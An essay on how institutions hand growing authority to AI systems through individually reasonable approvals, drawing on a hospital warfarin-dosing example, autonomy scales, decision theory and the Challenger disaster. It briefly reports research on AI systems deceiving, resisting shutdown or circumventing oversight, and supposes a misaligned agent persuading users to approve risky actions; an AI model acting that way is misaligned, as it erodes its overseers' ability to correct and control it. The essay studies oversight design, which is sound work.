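# How institutions hand control to an AI system through a series of reasonable approvals

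## What authority an AI system holds and how approvals enlarge it

An institution can hand control of a decision to an AI system without choosing to do so. People approve a modest use of the system, then a wider one, then the removal of a check that has come to look redundant. Each approval may be sensible given the facts at the time. But the institution may not review the total change, because people compare each proposal with last year's arrangement and nobody is responsible for comparing it with the original one.

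Suppose a hospital buys a tool that recommends doses of warfarin, a blood thinner that is harmful if the dose is too high or too low. At first, the tool suggests a dose and a doctor writes the order. After doctors accept nearly every suggestion for a year, the medication committee lets the tool fill in the order, so the doctor only has to sign it. Waiting for signatures delays doses at night, so the committee agrees that an order will go through after thirty minutes unless a doctor vetoes it. Because vetoes are rare, the committee later drops the waiting period and has a pharmacist check one order in twenty the next morning. The committee recorded good reasons for each of these three decisions, but it never voted on the overall change from a doctor choosing every dose to nobody ever checking nineteen doses in twenty.

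The tool's *authority* is the set of actions it may take, together with the human checks that apply to them. A *step* is one approved extension of that authority, which can be a new task, a wider permission or the removal of a check. The *baseline* is the arrangement the committee compares a step with when judging it. The committee used a moving baseline, the latest arrangement, so it compared sampling with a veto that hardly anyone used. A fixed baseline is an earlier arrangement that remains the point of comparison for all later steps, such as the one in place on the tool's first day. *Cumulative drift* is the total change in authority over many steps, measured from a fixed baseline.

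People can easily build a moving baseline into a procedure without ill intent. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) proposes that outside bodies issue certificates capping how independently an AI agent (software that takes actions through tools such as a browser or a database) may operate. A developer who gives the agent new tools would have to renew the certificate, but renewal may go faster when the updates are minor and the body has approved a prior version. That is reasonable for any single renewal, but over ten renewals the agent could gain a set of tools that the first reviewers never saw, while the cap on its independence stayed the same.

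### Three ways authority grows

A system's authority grows when it is allowed to do more kinds of things, when people check less of what it does, or when it gains the power to change the rules or the software that makes the decisions.

*Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (Safin and Balta, 2026) uses separate five-level scales for a system's range of action, which it calls agency, and for human checking, which it calls autonomy. The agency scale starts with reasoning over text that someone supplies, rises through read-only access to outside sources and drafts that a person can still amend, and ends with entries that are hard to undo, such as payments and final filings. The autonomy scale, taken from Feng and colleagues, goes by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver, observer. Letting the warfarin tool fill in orders extended its agency from producing a number to writing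 a draft into a record. The veto rule moved it on both scales, because the tool now placed live orders and no one had to agree first. If a committee's minutes record only "signature replaced by veto", they omit the change in agency.

Safin and Balta argue that a system's independence and its range of action should limit each other. The more a system acts alone, the fewer chances people have to correct it, so the narrower its range should be. A committee that considers new tasks in one meeting and whether to remove superfluous checks in another can easily increase both.

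People were grading machines like this long before AI agents existed. Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank published a ten-level scale in 1978 for operating undersea equipment remotely, and Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) developed it into a general account of automation in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*. At level 1 the computer offers no help. At level 4 it suggests one option, at level 5 it carries out that option if a person approves, at level 6 it allows a limited time for a veto, and at level 10 it acts without regard to the person. The hospital's first three arrangements sit at levels 4, 5 and 6. The last one fits badly because the scale describes how a person and a machine share a single decision, whereas "check one in twenty" is a rule about many decisions, most of which run at about level 8, where the computer informs people only if they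 ask.

Parasuraman and colleagues also split a task into four functions (acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out), each of which can have its own level of automation. The warfarin tool may have collected blood results automatically from the first day while a doctor made every choice, a difference that a single overall automation score would hide.

The newer scales keep the older one's focus on the individual task. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for sorting companies' in-house agents by risk, adopts the five user roles from Feng and colleagues. Feng and colleagues also point out that autonomy is a design decision separate from capability, so developers can require even a very capable agent to consult its user before each action. Better models are therefore a reason to extend authority, but someone still has to decide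 to do so.

None of these scales grades who may alter the arrangement. Tan (2026), in *Defining AI-Native Systems*, makes that the central question, for systems software such as databases and schedulers. Tan separates occupancy (who executes a decision) from revision authority (who may change how it gets made). A learned model that picks which data to drop from a fast memory may execute an enormous number of decisions while having no power to revise any of them. Tan's ladder of revision authority has three rungs:

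- Self-tuning: the AI adjusts settings inside a program that people wrote.
- Self-rewriting: it writes a new program to do the same job.
- Self-architecting: it revises the design, and with it the tests that a new version must pass. Tan considers this rung aspirational, partly because it is unclear who would check the rewritten checker.

Tan places two further powers outside the ladder, one over who or what decides at each point and one over the verification a change must pass before it takes effect.

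Tan holds that occupancy without revision authority is not autonomy. That works as a definition of a software property, but it would not help the hospital much, because a tool that doses thousands of patients without review holds a great deal of authority even if its formula never changes. Revision authority is better seen as an addition to the authority a system already has. Suppose the hospital lets the tool retune its formula on recent patients, or lets it pick which one order in twenty the pharmacist sees. The range of orders and the number of checks stay the same, but the tool's authority has grown considerably. Zheng, Pan and Lan (2026), in *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science*, treat changing an authorization rule as one more action over which someone must hold authority. That is formally right, but in practice this action has different consequences from the others, because whoever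 approves it also gives up the chance to approve or refuse some later changes. The tool's authority can then be extended further without a step that anyone could review.

Institutions can grant some of these powers and withhold others. *Accountable partial understanding* gives the example of a system that drafts a safety-critical update, which needs different authority from one that releases it to patients. In *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026), a human operator delegated the coding and much of the technical review to agents but kept control of what entered production and denied the agents access to production data. The difficulty then shifted to review, where the operator also had to judge how much the AI reviewer's evidence showed.

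### The right to decide and the actual decision

Whoever keeps the last word keeps *formal authority*, the right to decide, but *effective authority* belongs to whoever's judgement in fact settles the decision. The distinction comes from the economists Aghion and Tirole's *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997), which uses "real" instead of "effective".

Their model has a superior and a subordinate who must pick one project from several. The projects look alike until someone investigates, and at least one is so bad that choosing blindly is worse than doing nothing. The superior learns what the projects are worth with probability E, at a cost g(E) that rises ever more steeply with effort. The subordinate learns it with probability e. An informed superior picks her favourite, worth B to her. If only the subordinate is informed, she approves his proposal, which is worth αB to her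 on average, where α lies between 0 and 1 and measures how well his preferences match hers. Her expected payoff is

EB + (1 − E)eαB − g(E).

The middle term represents the case in which effective authority passes to the subordinate. With probability (1 − E)e, the subordinate's proposal decides the matter, although the superior could have overruled it. Rubber-stamping the proposal is her best choice given what she knows.

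The superior could be a doctor whose tool always proposes a dose, so that e = 1. If the doctor works out nine doses in ten independently, the tool's proposal determines the remaining one. If the doctor works out none, the tool's proposals determine all of them. The doctor signs every order in both cases, so the signatures don't show how many doses the doctor decided.

The model also implies how much checking is worthwhile for the superior. The optimal effort, E, satisfies (1 − αe)B = g′(E), where g′ is the burden of a little more checking. As the tool comes to have a good proposal every time, α and e approach 1, so the left side and the reason to check both approach zero. This holds for a perfectly rational doctor, even without automation bias, the tendency to follow automated advice despite contrary evidence.

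Aghion and Tirole's model only partly fits a dosing tool. Their subordinate has private interests and works harder when he expects to get his way, and neither is true of the tool. The model also treats information as all or nothing, while doctors often have partial knowledge. Its account of the superior does not require either assumption to hold exactly, and researchers have already applied it to AI. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) suggested modelling human control of robots this way. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) places the transfer of authority earlier in the process, when a system draws up the menu of options and frames the trade-offs. The system can acquire real authority this way while managers keep their formal sign-off.

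Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, describe the extreme case, in which a person's job is to approve a computation that is already final, as "a veneer of human oversight". For oversight to be better than this, Zheng and colleagues say the person approving must be able to inspect the evidence and the objections, ask for further checks, and actually override or escalate. By that standard, the hospital may have transferred the most authority when the tool began to fill in orders, although on paper that step transferred no decisions because the doctor still signed.

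### Takeovers, breaches and single mistakes

Much writing on loss of control concerns AI systems that work against the people in charge. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, use the International AI Safety Report's distinction between active and passive loss of control. In active loss of control, AI systems circumvent or oppose oversight. In passive loss of control, people delegate important decisions under competitive pressure or out of trust, until the decisions become too complex or opaque for anyone to intervene. Stepwise approval can lead to the passive kind even if the system has no hidden aim; the warfarin tool could be plain arithmetic. Uuk and colleagues graded 19 studies of properties such as deception and self-preservation and judged loss of control "weakly plausible", but they excluded the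 passive kind, so their verdict is not evidence for or against loss of control through stepwise delegation.

An agent that exceeds its permissions is a different problem from one whose permissions grow through approvals. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) define permissions as the authorizations a system has to use its capabilities, and they quote a US Senate bill from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal that defines loss of control. Nearly every clause of that definition describes a breach: a system acts against its instructions, operates beyond its intended scope, alters safety constraints without authorization, or subverts shutdown. The hospital's tool did none of this, so an auditor would find no violations in its logs. The two problems can overlap. Feng and colleagues raise the possibility that a misaligned agent could gradually persuade inattentive users to approve risky actions,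 in which case every step would be approved but the approvals would provide little protection.

The process also differs from a single badly judged approval, because a reader can go through all three files and object to none. If the committee had gone straight from suggested doses to spot checks, any mistake would be in a single file, where a later reader could find it.

### Two hard cases

Suppose the warfarin tool makes half as many dosing errors as the doctors did. Putting it in charge still counts as drift, even if the word seems perverse for a change that helps patients, because drift measures the transfer of authority, whether or not the outcome is good. If only harmful transfers counted, nobody could tell whether drift had occurred until the results came in, and a committee confident of good results would have no reason to measure it. Handing over more authority is sometimes the right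 decision. Feng and colleagues accept that human intervention makes the result worse in some tasks. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, hold that delegation alone does not amount to disempowerment, the lasting loss of human influence, because people may keep effective decision rights, replacements for the system, and institutions able to revise the arrangement. Large drift is a reason to examine the whole arrangement, and the examination may well end in approval.

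In the opposite case, the tool and the rule that "a doctor signs every order" stay the same, but the number of orders per doctor rises from 20 a shift to 200. Aghion and Tirole model almost exactly this situation. When a superior has m subordinates, her cost depends on her total effort across all of them, and the condition for her best effort becomes (1 − αe)B = g′(mE). Here, each order corresponds to one subordinate's proposal. If the tool always has a proposal ready and the quality of its proposals doesn't change, the left side is constant, so total checking, mE, stays constant as m grows. A doctor who worked out 90% of 20 doses will work out 9% of 200, so the tool's share of the decisions rises from 10% to 91% with no change in anyone's permissions.

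Aghion and Tirole find that a well-run firm deliberately overloads its managers to some extent, because subordinates show more initiative when their boss has no time to interfere. A dosing tool has no initiative to encourage, so the hospital loses control without gaining that benefit.

Whether this counts as a step depends on why each doctor had more orders to sign. Often somebody approved a change, such as a rollout to five more wards or a smaller night shift, as a staffing matter. That approval was in effect a step, though nobody put it to the medication committee as one. If patients simply kept arriving, there was no step, and a list of past approvals would show zero drift even though effective authority had moved almost entirely to the tool. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) draw on the management idea of span of control, the number of workers one manager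 can effectively supervise, and call it crucial to establish how many agents an expert can oversee without excessive fatigue or error. For "a doctor signs every order" to keep its meaning, a hospital would have to write the number of orders per doctor into the rule.

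## Why acceptable steps can add up to an unacceptable result

The hospital committee in the warfarin example approved three defensible changes. But if someone had asked the committee on the first day to let nineteen doses in twenty go out unchecked, it might well have refused. The argument that this can happen without any obviously bad approval runs as follows:

1. The institution judges each step on its own, against the arrangement in force at the time.
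2. Every step passes.
3. The harms of the steps accumulate, or make one another worse, in a way that the test for single steps leaves out.
4. The institution also has a standard for the arrangement as a whole, which it would apply if somebody asked it to.
5. So the final arrangement can fall short of that standard even though every step towards it passed.

The conclusion is only that this can happen. A long series of approvals may also end somewhere good.

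There is a serious objection even to this modest conclusion. Suppose every step really is an improvement on the state before it. Then the second arrangement is better than the first, the third is better than the second, and the last must be better than the first. If V(k) is the value of the arrangement after k steps, then

V(n) − V(0) = [V(1) − V(0)] + [V(2) − V(1)] + … + [V(n) − V(n − 1)],

and a sum of positive terms is positive. Anyone who thinks the hospital ended up worse off must therefore find a step that made things worse, or give up the assumption that "better than" works like a sum. The next example takes the first route.

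### Twenty classes of decision

Suppose an institution can hand an AI system 20 classes of decision, one at a time. Each class saves 1 unit, and the total expected harm, in the same units, is 0.1 times the square of the number of classes handed over. The first class saves 1 unit and adds 0.1 units of expected harm. A reviewer who assesses each later class as if it were the only one handed over will get the same two figures each time, approve all 20 and record a total gain of 18 units.

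The harm grows with the square of the number of classes because the classes affect one another. The formula is equivalent to adding 0.1 for each class and 0.2 for each pair of classes. In a hospital, one class might be warfarin doses and another the choice of antibiotic. Some antibiotics strengthen the effect of warfarin, so a poor choice of antibiotic is more dangerous when no doctor is working out the warfarin dose. The sixth class adds 0.1 by itself and 0.2 for each of the five classes the system already has, so it adds 1.1 in total, which is more than it saves.

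| Classes handed over | Harm of the latest step, judged alone | Harm it actually adds | Total net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| 5 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 2.5 |
| 6 | 0.1 | 1.1 | 2.4 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 1.9 | 0 |
| 20 | 0.1 | 3.9 | −20 |

Net benefit peaks at five classes and falls to zero at ten. At twenty, the institution is 20 units worse off than if it had never begun, although its records show a gain of 18. The 38-unit difference comes entirely from the 190 pairs of classes, each of which subtracts 0.2 units.

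The objection is right about this case. Fifteen of the twenty steps made things worse, and a reviewer who asked how much harm each class would add to the existing arrangement would have stopped after the fifth. That reviewer would still have been judging one step at a time, so the fault lies in how the institution measured the steps. Checking only that the institution was still better off than at the start would have worked less well, because it would have let the sixth to ninth classes through.

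Measuring the risk correctly is hard, though, because the reviewer has to know how each new class interacts with all the earlier ones. That means five interactions for the sixth class and nineteen for the twentieth. A form that covers only the risks of the proposed use won't collect that information.

### Rules that tolerate a small loss

Reviewers often ask whether a change does acceptably little damage rather than whether it is an improvement. Suppose the people checking a system have a *catch rate* of 90%, meaning they stop 90% of its faulty actions. The institution permits any change that lowers the catch rate by no more than one percentage point from its latest value. After 40 approvals, the rate can be as low as 50%, so half of the faulty actions get through instead of a tenth.

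Forty small losses add up to a large one, even if there are no interactions and every measurement was correct. The same addition that supported the objection now counts against it. Whoever wrote the rule presumably meant to limit the total decline, but the rule limits only the decline at each step.

A 50% catch rate may be acceptable. If each change saved enough to justify losing one point, all 40 together may justify losing 40 points. But the rule doesn't take savings into account, so complying with it isn't evidence that the trade was good. The rule may also leave out a minimum that the institution has in mind. If people would consider the check inadequate below 80%, the eleventh approval crosses that line, even though it lowers the catch rate by one point, just as the tenth did.

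A stricter rule would permit only changes that leave things no worse than they are now. Even this rule can fail when the alternatives are hard to compare. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) gives the example of Kay, for whom a six-day beach holiday with her children is neither better nor worse than a two-month painting course. The two aren't equally good either, because adding a seventh day to the holiday wouldn't make it better than the course. If Kay has booked the seven-day holiday, she could exchange it for the course and then exchange the course for the six-day holiday. Each exchange gives her something no worse than what she had, but after both she has lost a day at the beach and gained nothing. Similarly, a hospital could give up personal attention for speed in one reform and speed for attention in the next, and end up with less attention than it had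 at first and no more speed.

### The self-torturer

Some philosophers think the problem can have a deeper cause than a badly chosen test. In *The puzzle of the self-torturer*, Quinn (1990) imagined a person wearing a device that passes an electric current through his body. It has 1,001 settings, from 0 (painless) to 1,000 (excruciating). Once a week he may move up one setting and receive $10,000, but he can never go back down. He can't feel any difference between neighbouring settings, so each week he seems to gain $10,000 and lose nothing. If he moves up every week, he ends up in such pain that he would give back all the money to return to 0.

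He prefers setting 1 to setting 0, setting 2 to setting 1 and so on up the dial, yet he prefers 0 to 1,000. His preferences are not *transitive*. If they were, preferring A to B and B to C would mean that he also preferred A to C. The objection relies on transitivity to add up the improvements. If preferences like his can be reasonable, a committee could be right to prefer each step to the state before it and also right to reject the result.

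*Self torture and group beneficence* (Arntzenius and McCarthy 1997) defends the standard theory of rational choice against Quinn. It gives the self-torturer a trial period in which he tries the settings in different orders, describes how each one feels, and then checks how often he used each description. Since the two ends of the dial feel very different, the frequencies must change somewhere between neighbouring settings. He might call one setting "moderately painful" 3.7% of the time and the next one 4% of the time. If he cares about pain, he should count that as a small increase in the pain he can expect. Money also matters less to him as he gets richer, so at some setting another $10,000 will no longer be worth the increase.

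Voorhoeve and Binmore point out in *Transitivity, the Sorites Paradox, and Similarity-Based Decision-Making* that the same conclusion follows from logic alone. If setting 0 is painless and every setting feels exactly like the one before, then setting 1,000 is painless too, which contradicts the story. This holds even if the person's perception is limited. A meter that displays only whole kilovolts is crude, but if the voltage keeps rising in tiny increments, the display will change at one of them. Two settings may still be indistinguishable when someone compares only those two, back and forth, even though the sensation changes over the whole series.

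Voorhoeve and Binmore also consider a version in which the person knows that each step hurts slightly more and takes the money anyway. They trace this to a common shortcut, studied earlier by the psychologist Amos Tversky and the economist Ariel Rubinstein, in which people compare two options feature by feature, ignore a feature on which the options are similar, and choose based on the rest. Suppose three job applicants score 2, 3 and 4 for intelligence and 6, 4 and 2 for experience, and an employer who cares most about intelligence ignores differences of one point. The employer chooses the first applicant over the second, and the second over the third, because of their experience. But the employer chooses the third over the first, because the gap in intelligence is now too big to ignore, so the choices form a cycle.

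A committee can easily use this shortcut. It judges the risk after a change to be "about the same as now", leaves risk out of the comparison, and approves the change because it saves two hours a night. At the next meeting it leaves out the risk again. Tversky's experimental subjects generally accepted that they had made a mistake when they learned that their choices were circular, but Voorhoeve and Binmore think people might still feel drawn to choose the same way a second time. They suggest valuing every setting against setting 0, which amounts to using a fixed baseline.

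### Whether a series can be wrong when no step is

Tenenbaum and Raffman, in *Vague Projects and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer*, think the standard theory still misses something. One of their replies is that nothing guarantees the self-torturer will reach the setting where the money stops being worth the pain before the setting where he would pay everything back. This reply is weak because, if the value of his situation can be measured at all, it can't fall below its starting level unless at least one step along the way was a net loss.

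Their example of smoking is harder to answer. Suppose each cigarette has the same small, independent chance of starting a cancer. Then every cigarette offers the same trade-off, so there is no point at which smoking another stops being worth the risk. They argue that the standard theory allows a person with stable preferences only to smoke always or never, although smoking a few cigarettes and then quitting seems perfectly sensible.

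Small risks can add up over a series of approvals. If each of 40 steps carries an independent 1% chance of disaster, the chance of at least one disaster is about 33%. On the standard theory, if each gain outweighs a 1% chance of disaster and the gains simply add up, then 40 gains outweigh a 33% chance. On this view, a committee that can't accept 33% must have given disaster too little weight at the first step. Tenenbaum and Raffman would allow the committee to accept a single 1% risk but reject the 33% total.

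Tenenbaum and Raffman compare this to writing a book. On any afternoon the writer can read one more newspaper article and still finish the book, but not if she does so every time she would rather read than write. She has to work on enough afternoons, and nothing determines which ones. They call the possible failure "top-down irrationality", in which a pattern of actions is irrational although no single action in it is. If they are right, an institution can be at fault for its final arrangement even when no reviewer can identify an approval that should have been refused.

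They also describe an amnesiac self-torturer, who forgets the earlier settings, thinks an accident caused his pain and doesn't expect another offer. He seems reasonable every time he takes the money, unlike the original self-torturer, who knows about the series. Institutions can put their staff in the amnesiac's position. If a committee's members change every two years and its forms describe only the current proposal, each member may decide sensibly given what they know, even though the archive contains the whole series. The fault then lies mostly with whoever designed the procedure.

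Defenders of the standard theory have replied. Elson, in *Tenenbaum and Raffman on Vague Projects, the Self-Torturer, and the Sorites*, argues that the self-torturer doesn't justify radically revising the theory. If the case is only an instance of the paradox of the heap, in which removing one grain never seems to stop a heap from being a heap, it is a puzzle about vagueness in general. Budolfson (2024), in *Rationality, Choice Theory, Self-Torture, and Coherence*, compares the self-torturer to a society deciding how much pollution to allow. The benefits of production justify the first units of pollution but not later ones, so there is a best amount in between. The 20 classes of decision follow the same pattern.

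But Budolfson also describes a person who starts at the best setting, knows it, and gets a single offer of $10,000 to move up by one. The move makes him worse off overall, but the extra pain seems insignificant and the money doesn't, so accepting may seem reasonable. The sixth class of decision is a similar offer. It saves 1 but produces a net loss of only 0.1, and a committee might approve it even with the full table in front of it.

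Budolfson doubts that anyone could identify the best setting in advance or recognise it on reaching it. The practical advice is to continue until one can tell the best point has passed, then stop. In the 20-class example, this works well if the institution notices quickly. It loses 0.1 of the gain if it goes one class too far, and all 2.5 if it goes five too far.

An institution can act without settling this dispute, because both sides agree that the self-torturer should stop before the end. For most approvals, the standard theory is the more useful guide because reviewers who follow it look for the harm they have left out. Tenenbaum and Raffman's view matters most for rare disasters, where every step may carry the same small risk and reviewers won't find a single step that made the total risk unacceptable.

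### When many people make the small decisions

The self-torturer makes every choice and feels all the pain himself, but in an institution, one person may approve a step while others bear its effects. The economist Alfred Kahn described a related problem in *The Tyranny of Small Decisions* (1966), quoted in Futility Closet's *A Closed Road* (2016). He argued that consumers can suffer from their own free choices when each choice covers too little. If a hundred consumers each choose x, the market delivers X, a hundred times x, even though the same consumers might have voted against X if asked.

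In transport, for example, people choose between a car, a plane and a train after others have already spent heavily on roads and airports. Living Economics, an educational website, suggests that travellers might have chosen trains more often if some of that money had gone to railways. But each traveller chooses only how to make one journey. The site adds that only a government can put the larger decision about transport spending to voters, and that it often fails to do so because of special interests or a lack of foresight.

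Department heads in a hospital can be in the same position as those travellers. Each decides whether to use an AI system, given what the other departments have already done, and none of them votes on whether the whole hospital should depend on it. A hospital has an advantage over a market, because its board could ask that question.

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) imagined a thousand torturers and a thousand victims. Each torturer presses a button that increases the current through every victim by a thousandth of the full amount. No victim notices the effect of any single press, but by the end all of them are in severe pain. Each torturer could claim to have made nobody's pain noticeably worse. Parfit concluded that it is a mistake to ignore an effect just because nobody can perceive it, and that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together cause harm.

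Shrader-Frechette (1987) accepts Parfit's conclusion about imperceptible effects but finds the three main arguments for it highly questionable. One of them is that a pain can become less bad by an amount too small to notice. Reasoning about institutions doesn't have to rely on that claim, because the small harms they cause are usually small probabilities of ordinary harms. Suppose a change causes one additional missed error in every 100,000 orders. No ward will notice it, but a health system that handles ten million orders a year will miss another hundred errors.

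### When the argument goes through

Five conditions make the argument work in practice, and all of them can hold even if the reviewers' own standards never change.

An institution might ignore interactions between steps. If the 20 classes of decision didn't affect one another, the harm from each would be 0.1 and the recorded gain of 18 would be correct. So a long list of approvals isn't a warning sign in itself, but it becomes one when the steps depend on the same thing, such as a small group of people who check all of them.

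A moving baseline, where reviewers compare each step with the result of the last approval, is dangerous when the rule tolerates a small loss or reviewers treat a small loss as zero, because each comparison leaves out the losses already approved. It does no damage if reviewers measure the added harm exactly and refuse every net loss.

A single step may cause a decline too small to detect. Suppose a hospital tests its catch rate with seeded flaws, known faults placed among real cases. To detect a fall from 90% to 89% reliably (with a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of noticing a real fall), it would need nearly 15,000 seeded flaws before the change and the same number after. To detect a fall from 90% to 50%, it would need only about 20 each time. If each of 40 changes lowered the rate by one percentage point, the hospital could test honestly after every change, find no significant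 decline in most of the tests, and still lose almost half of its ability to catch errors.

A step may harm people other than the person who approves it. Suppose a different department head controls each of the 20 classes, and the harm from each pair of classes falls equally on the two departments involved. Each head measures perfectly but counts only the harm to their own department. The sixth head counts a harm of 0.6 instead of 1.1 and goes ahead. The ninth counts 0.9 and also goes ahead, and only the tenth finds nothing to gain. The nine handovers leave the hospital with a net benefit of 0.9, although it could have had 2.5. Correct review by each department would not have prevented this, because no department had a reason to count the harm to the others.

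Finally, a step may remove the option of going back. An institution that reaches eight classes and realises that it should have stopped at five is 0.9 short of the best result. That loss ends if the institution takes three classes back, but it may be permanent if the staff who used to make those decisions have left. The step in which the institution let the last of them go may have saved as much as the previous step and caused no additional errors that year, so a reviewer looking only at savings and errors would have had no reason to object.

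## How one approval makes the next one easier to grant

Earlier approvals can change the standards reviewers apply to later ones. The legal scholar Eugene Volokh studied this effect in legislatures and courts. His paper *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope* (2003) defines a slippery slope as any case in which decision A, which you might find appealing, makes it materially more likely that other people will bring about decision B, which you oppose. Even if someone could draw a sensible line between A and B, the risk of B depends on whether the people who vote next will draw it.

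Volokh thinks slippery slopes would be unlikely if voters were fully rational, had unlimited time, and always preferred a compromise to the extreme they liked least. An unpopular later measure would then stay unpopular after the first measure was adopted. Real voters often don't fit that description, and the first measure can also change who the voters are.

### Four mechanisms

A first approval may pay for equipment, data or experience that makes the second one cheaper. Suppose a hospital board is considering an AI system that sorts referrals by urgency. Connecting it to the patient records costs $2 million, whether the board has a nurse confirm each decision or lets the system sort referrals alone.

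| Members | View | Install it, with a nurse | Then drop the nurse | Install it without a nurse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | Want full automation, but would accept a nurse | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 4 | Want the system only with a nurse | Yes | No | No |
| 5 | Think it costs too much, but would want to save on nurses once it is paid for | No | Yes | No |
| 3 | Oppose any such system | No | No | No |
| Votes in favour | | 12 | 13 | 8 |

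The board would reject full automation if someone proposed it at the start, but it gets there in two votes without any member changing their mind. The votes of the four members who insisted on a nurse made this possible. Volokh's own example follows the same pattern, with street cameras first and face recognition second. He adds that experience also makes the next step easier, because an agency that has made its early mistakes on a modest project can promise a smoother start to a bigger one.

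Approvals can also change people's attitudes. Suppose a school district lets an AI system mark weekly quizzes because teachers can correct the marks before they count towards a grade. Two years later, someone proposes that it mark final exams and cites the quiz decision as proof that the district trusts AI marking. The original reason doesn't cover exams, but few people remember it. Volokh points out that relying on past decisions can be rational. Someone who knows little about peyote may reasonably take its illegality as evidence that it is dangerous, since Congress presumably consulted experts. He conjectures that the effect is stronger when people have no firm views, trust the institution and find the subject complicated. All three conditions are often true of a committee considering AI.

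Small changes may get through because hardly anyone examines them. A hypothetical bank lets an AI assistant issue refunds of up to $50, and its directors later raise the limit by 20% twenty times, to more than $1,900. The directors save their time for large proposals and defer to staff on small ones. Anyone who objects to a rise from $50 to $60 also risks looking petty. Volokh suggests that judges similarly look harder at a precedent that is far from the others than at one in a tight cluster. A proposal to go straight from $50 to $1,900 would have stood out more than the final increase from about $1,600.

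Finally, a step can change who is consulted about the next one. A hypothetical insurer consults the 100 people in its claims department before automating more work. At first, 70 are assessors and 30 are technical staff. Full automation is opposed by 80% of the assessors and 20% of the technical staff, or 62 people in total. The insurer then automates routine claims and replaces departing assessors with technical staff until there are 40 assessors and 60 technical staff. If opinion within each group stays the same, only 44 people now oppose full automation.

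These mechanisms show how slippage can happen, but not how often. Volokh relies mainly on hypothetical examples, and he says he hasn't looked closely at administrative decisions, which are the nearest equivalent to a hospital committee's approvals. The best-known case from inside an organisation is NASA's.

### Accepted damage on the space shuttle

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven, because hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of its booster rockets. Two rubber O-rings sealed each joint, the second meant as a backup for the first. The sociologist Diane Vaughan used the case to describe the *normalization of deviance*, in which people repeatedly reclassify a departure from expected performance as acceptable until it no longer looks like one.

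The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident traced the damage flight by flight. Neither NASA nor Morton Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, had expected hot gas to touch the O-rings. After the second shuttle flight, in November 1981, inspectors found that gas had eroded one of them by 0.053 inches. In late 1982, NASA managers accepted that the second ring might not seal once pressure had bent the joint. NASA's own rules required the seal to survive a failure, so officials waived the requirement in March 1983, less than a week before the next launch.

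Inspectors found O-ring erosion in two joints after a flight in February 1984. Thiokol calculated that a jet of gas could remove at most 0.090 inches from a ring, and a laboratory test had shown that a ring would still seal with 0.095 inches missing. With that margin of 0.005 inches, managers approved the next flight while "accepting the possibility of some O-ring erosion", damage that nobody had expected in 1981.

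In January 1985, hot gas got past the first of two O-rings sealing a joint in a space shuttle booster and heated the second. Thiokol, which made the booster, concluded that "the condition is not desirable but is acceptable". NASA's top-level review accepted it partly because the second ring served as a backup, although NASA had officially stopped relying on that backup more than two years earlier.

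That June, engineers opened a nozzle joint on a booster that had flown in April. The first ring had never sealed, and gas had eroded it by 0.171 inches, nearly twice the supposed maximum. The second ring had eroded too. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project, imposed a formal constraint on launches and then waived it for every later flight. He told the Commission that the constraint meant checking whether the latest observations were "within our experience base". Each damaged shuttle that came home safely widened the range of damage that met this test.

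Vaughan, in *System Effects*, explains why this made sense to the people involved. A flight with damage was often followed by one with less damage or none, which suggested that the latest fix had worked. Engineers blamed some of the worst damage on freak conditions, and they saw lesser damage so often that it came to look normal. Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision* quotes her insisting that nobody was playing "Russian roulette", because engineering analysis and successful flights had convinced people that it was safe to fly. The Commission was harsher and thought managers had taken growing risks apparently "because they got away with it the last time".

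Vaughan notes that NASA always halted flights to fix clear threats, such as a cracked fuel duct in the main engine, but its standard slipped for ambiguous problems that the shuttle seemed to tolerate. The same thing happened with the foam that broke off the shuttle's fuel tank and led to the loss of Columbia in 2003. Both histories were written after a disaster, and Vaughan warns that hindsight draws attention to what went wrong and away from the mistakes people avoided.

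### Pressure from cost and workload

The Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen proposed a more general model in *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society* (1997). He pictured an organisation's daily work as a point moving within three boundaries. Crossing the first bankrupts the organisation, crossing the second gives staff more work than they can bear, and crossing the third leads to an accident. People constantly try small variations in how they work. Managers favour the cheaper ones and staff favour the easier ones, so the point tends to move away from the first two boundaries and towards the third.

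People notice costs and tiredness every day, but they may not see the accident boundary until they cross it. Rasmussen thought layers of protection make the boundary even harder to see, because removing one of several checks usually has no visible effect. In the warfarin example, the hospital saw fewer delays at night as soon as it replaced signatures with a veto. It would have seen the loss of protection only if the tool had proposed a dangerous dose and a doctor had failed to veto it in time.

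Success can add to the pressure. Vaughan describes how safe missions after Challenger strengthened the belief that the shuttle was a routine vehicle, which made cuts to safety staff seem legitimate. An organisation that saves money by removing a check may likewise build the saving into next year's budget, so that restoring the check looks like a new expense. Competition also adds to the pressure, as it does among AI companies.

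Rasmussen's model is qualitative. It predicts the direction of movement, but a committee can't use it to calculate the speed or the distance to the accident boundary.

### The foot in the door

Psychologists have tested whether agreeing to a small request makes a person more likely to agree to a large one. In *Compliance Without Pressure* (1966), Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser had a caller phone women in Palo Alto, California, and ask a few questions about the soap they used. Three days later, the caller asked them to let five or six men spend two hours in their homes listing their household products. Of the women who had answered the questions, 53% agreed, compared with 22% of other women who heard only the large request.

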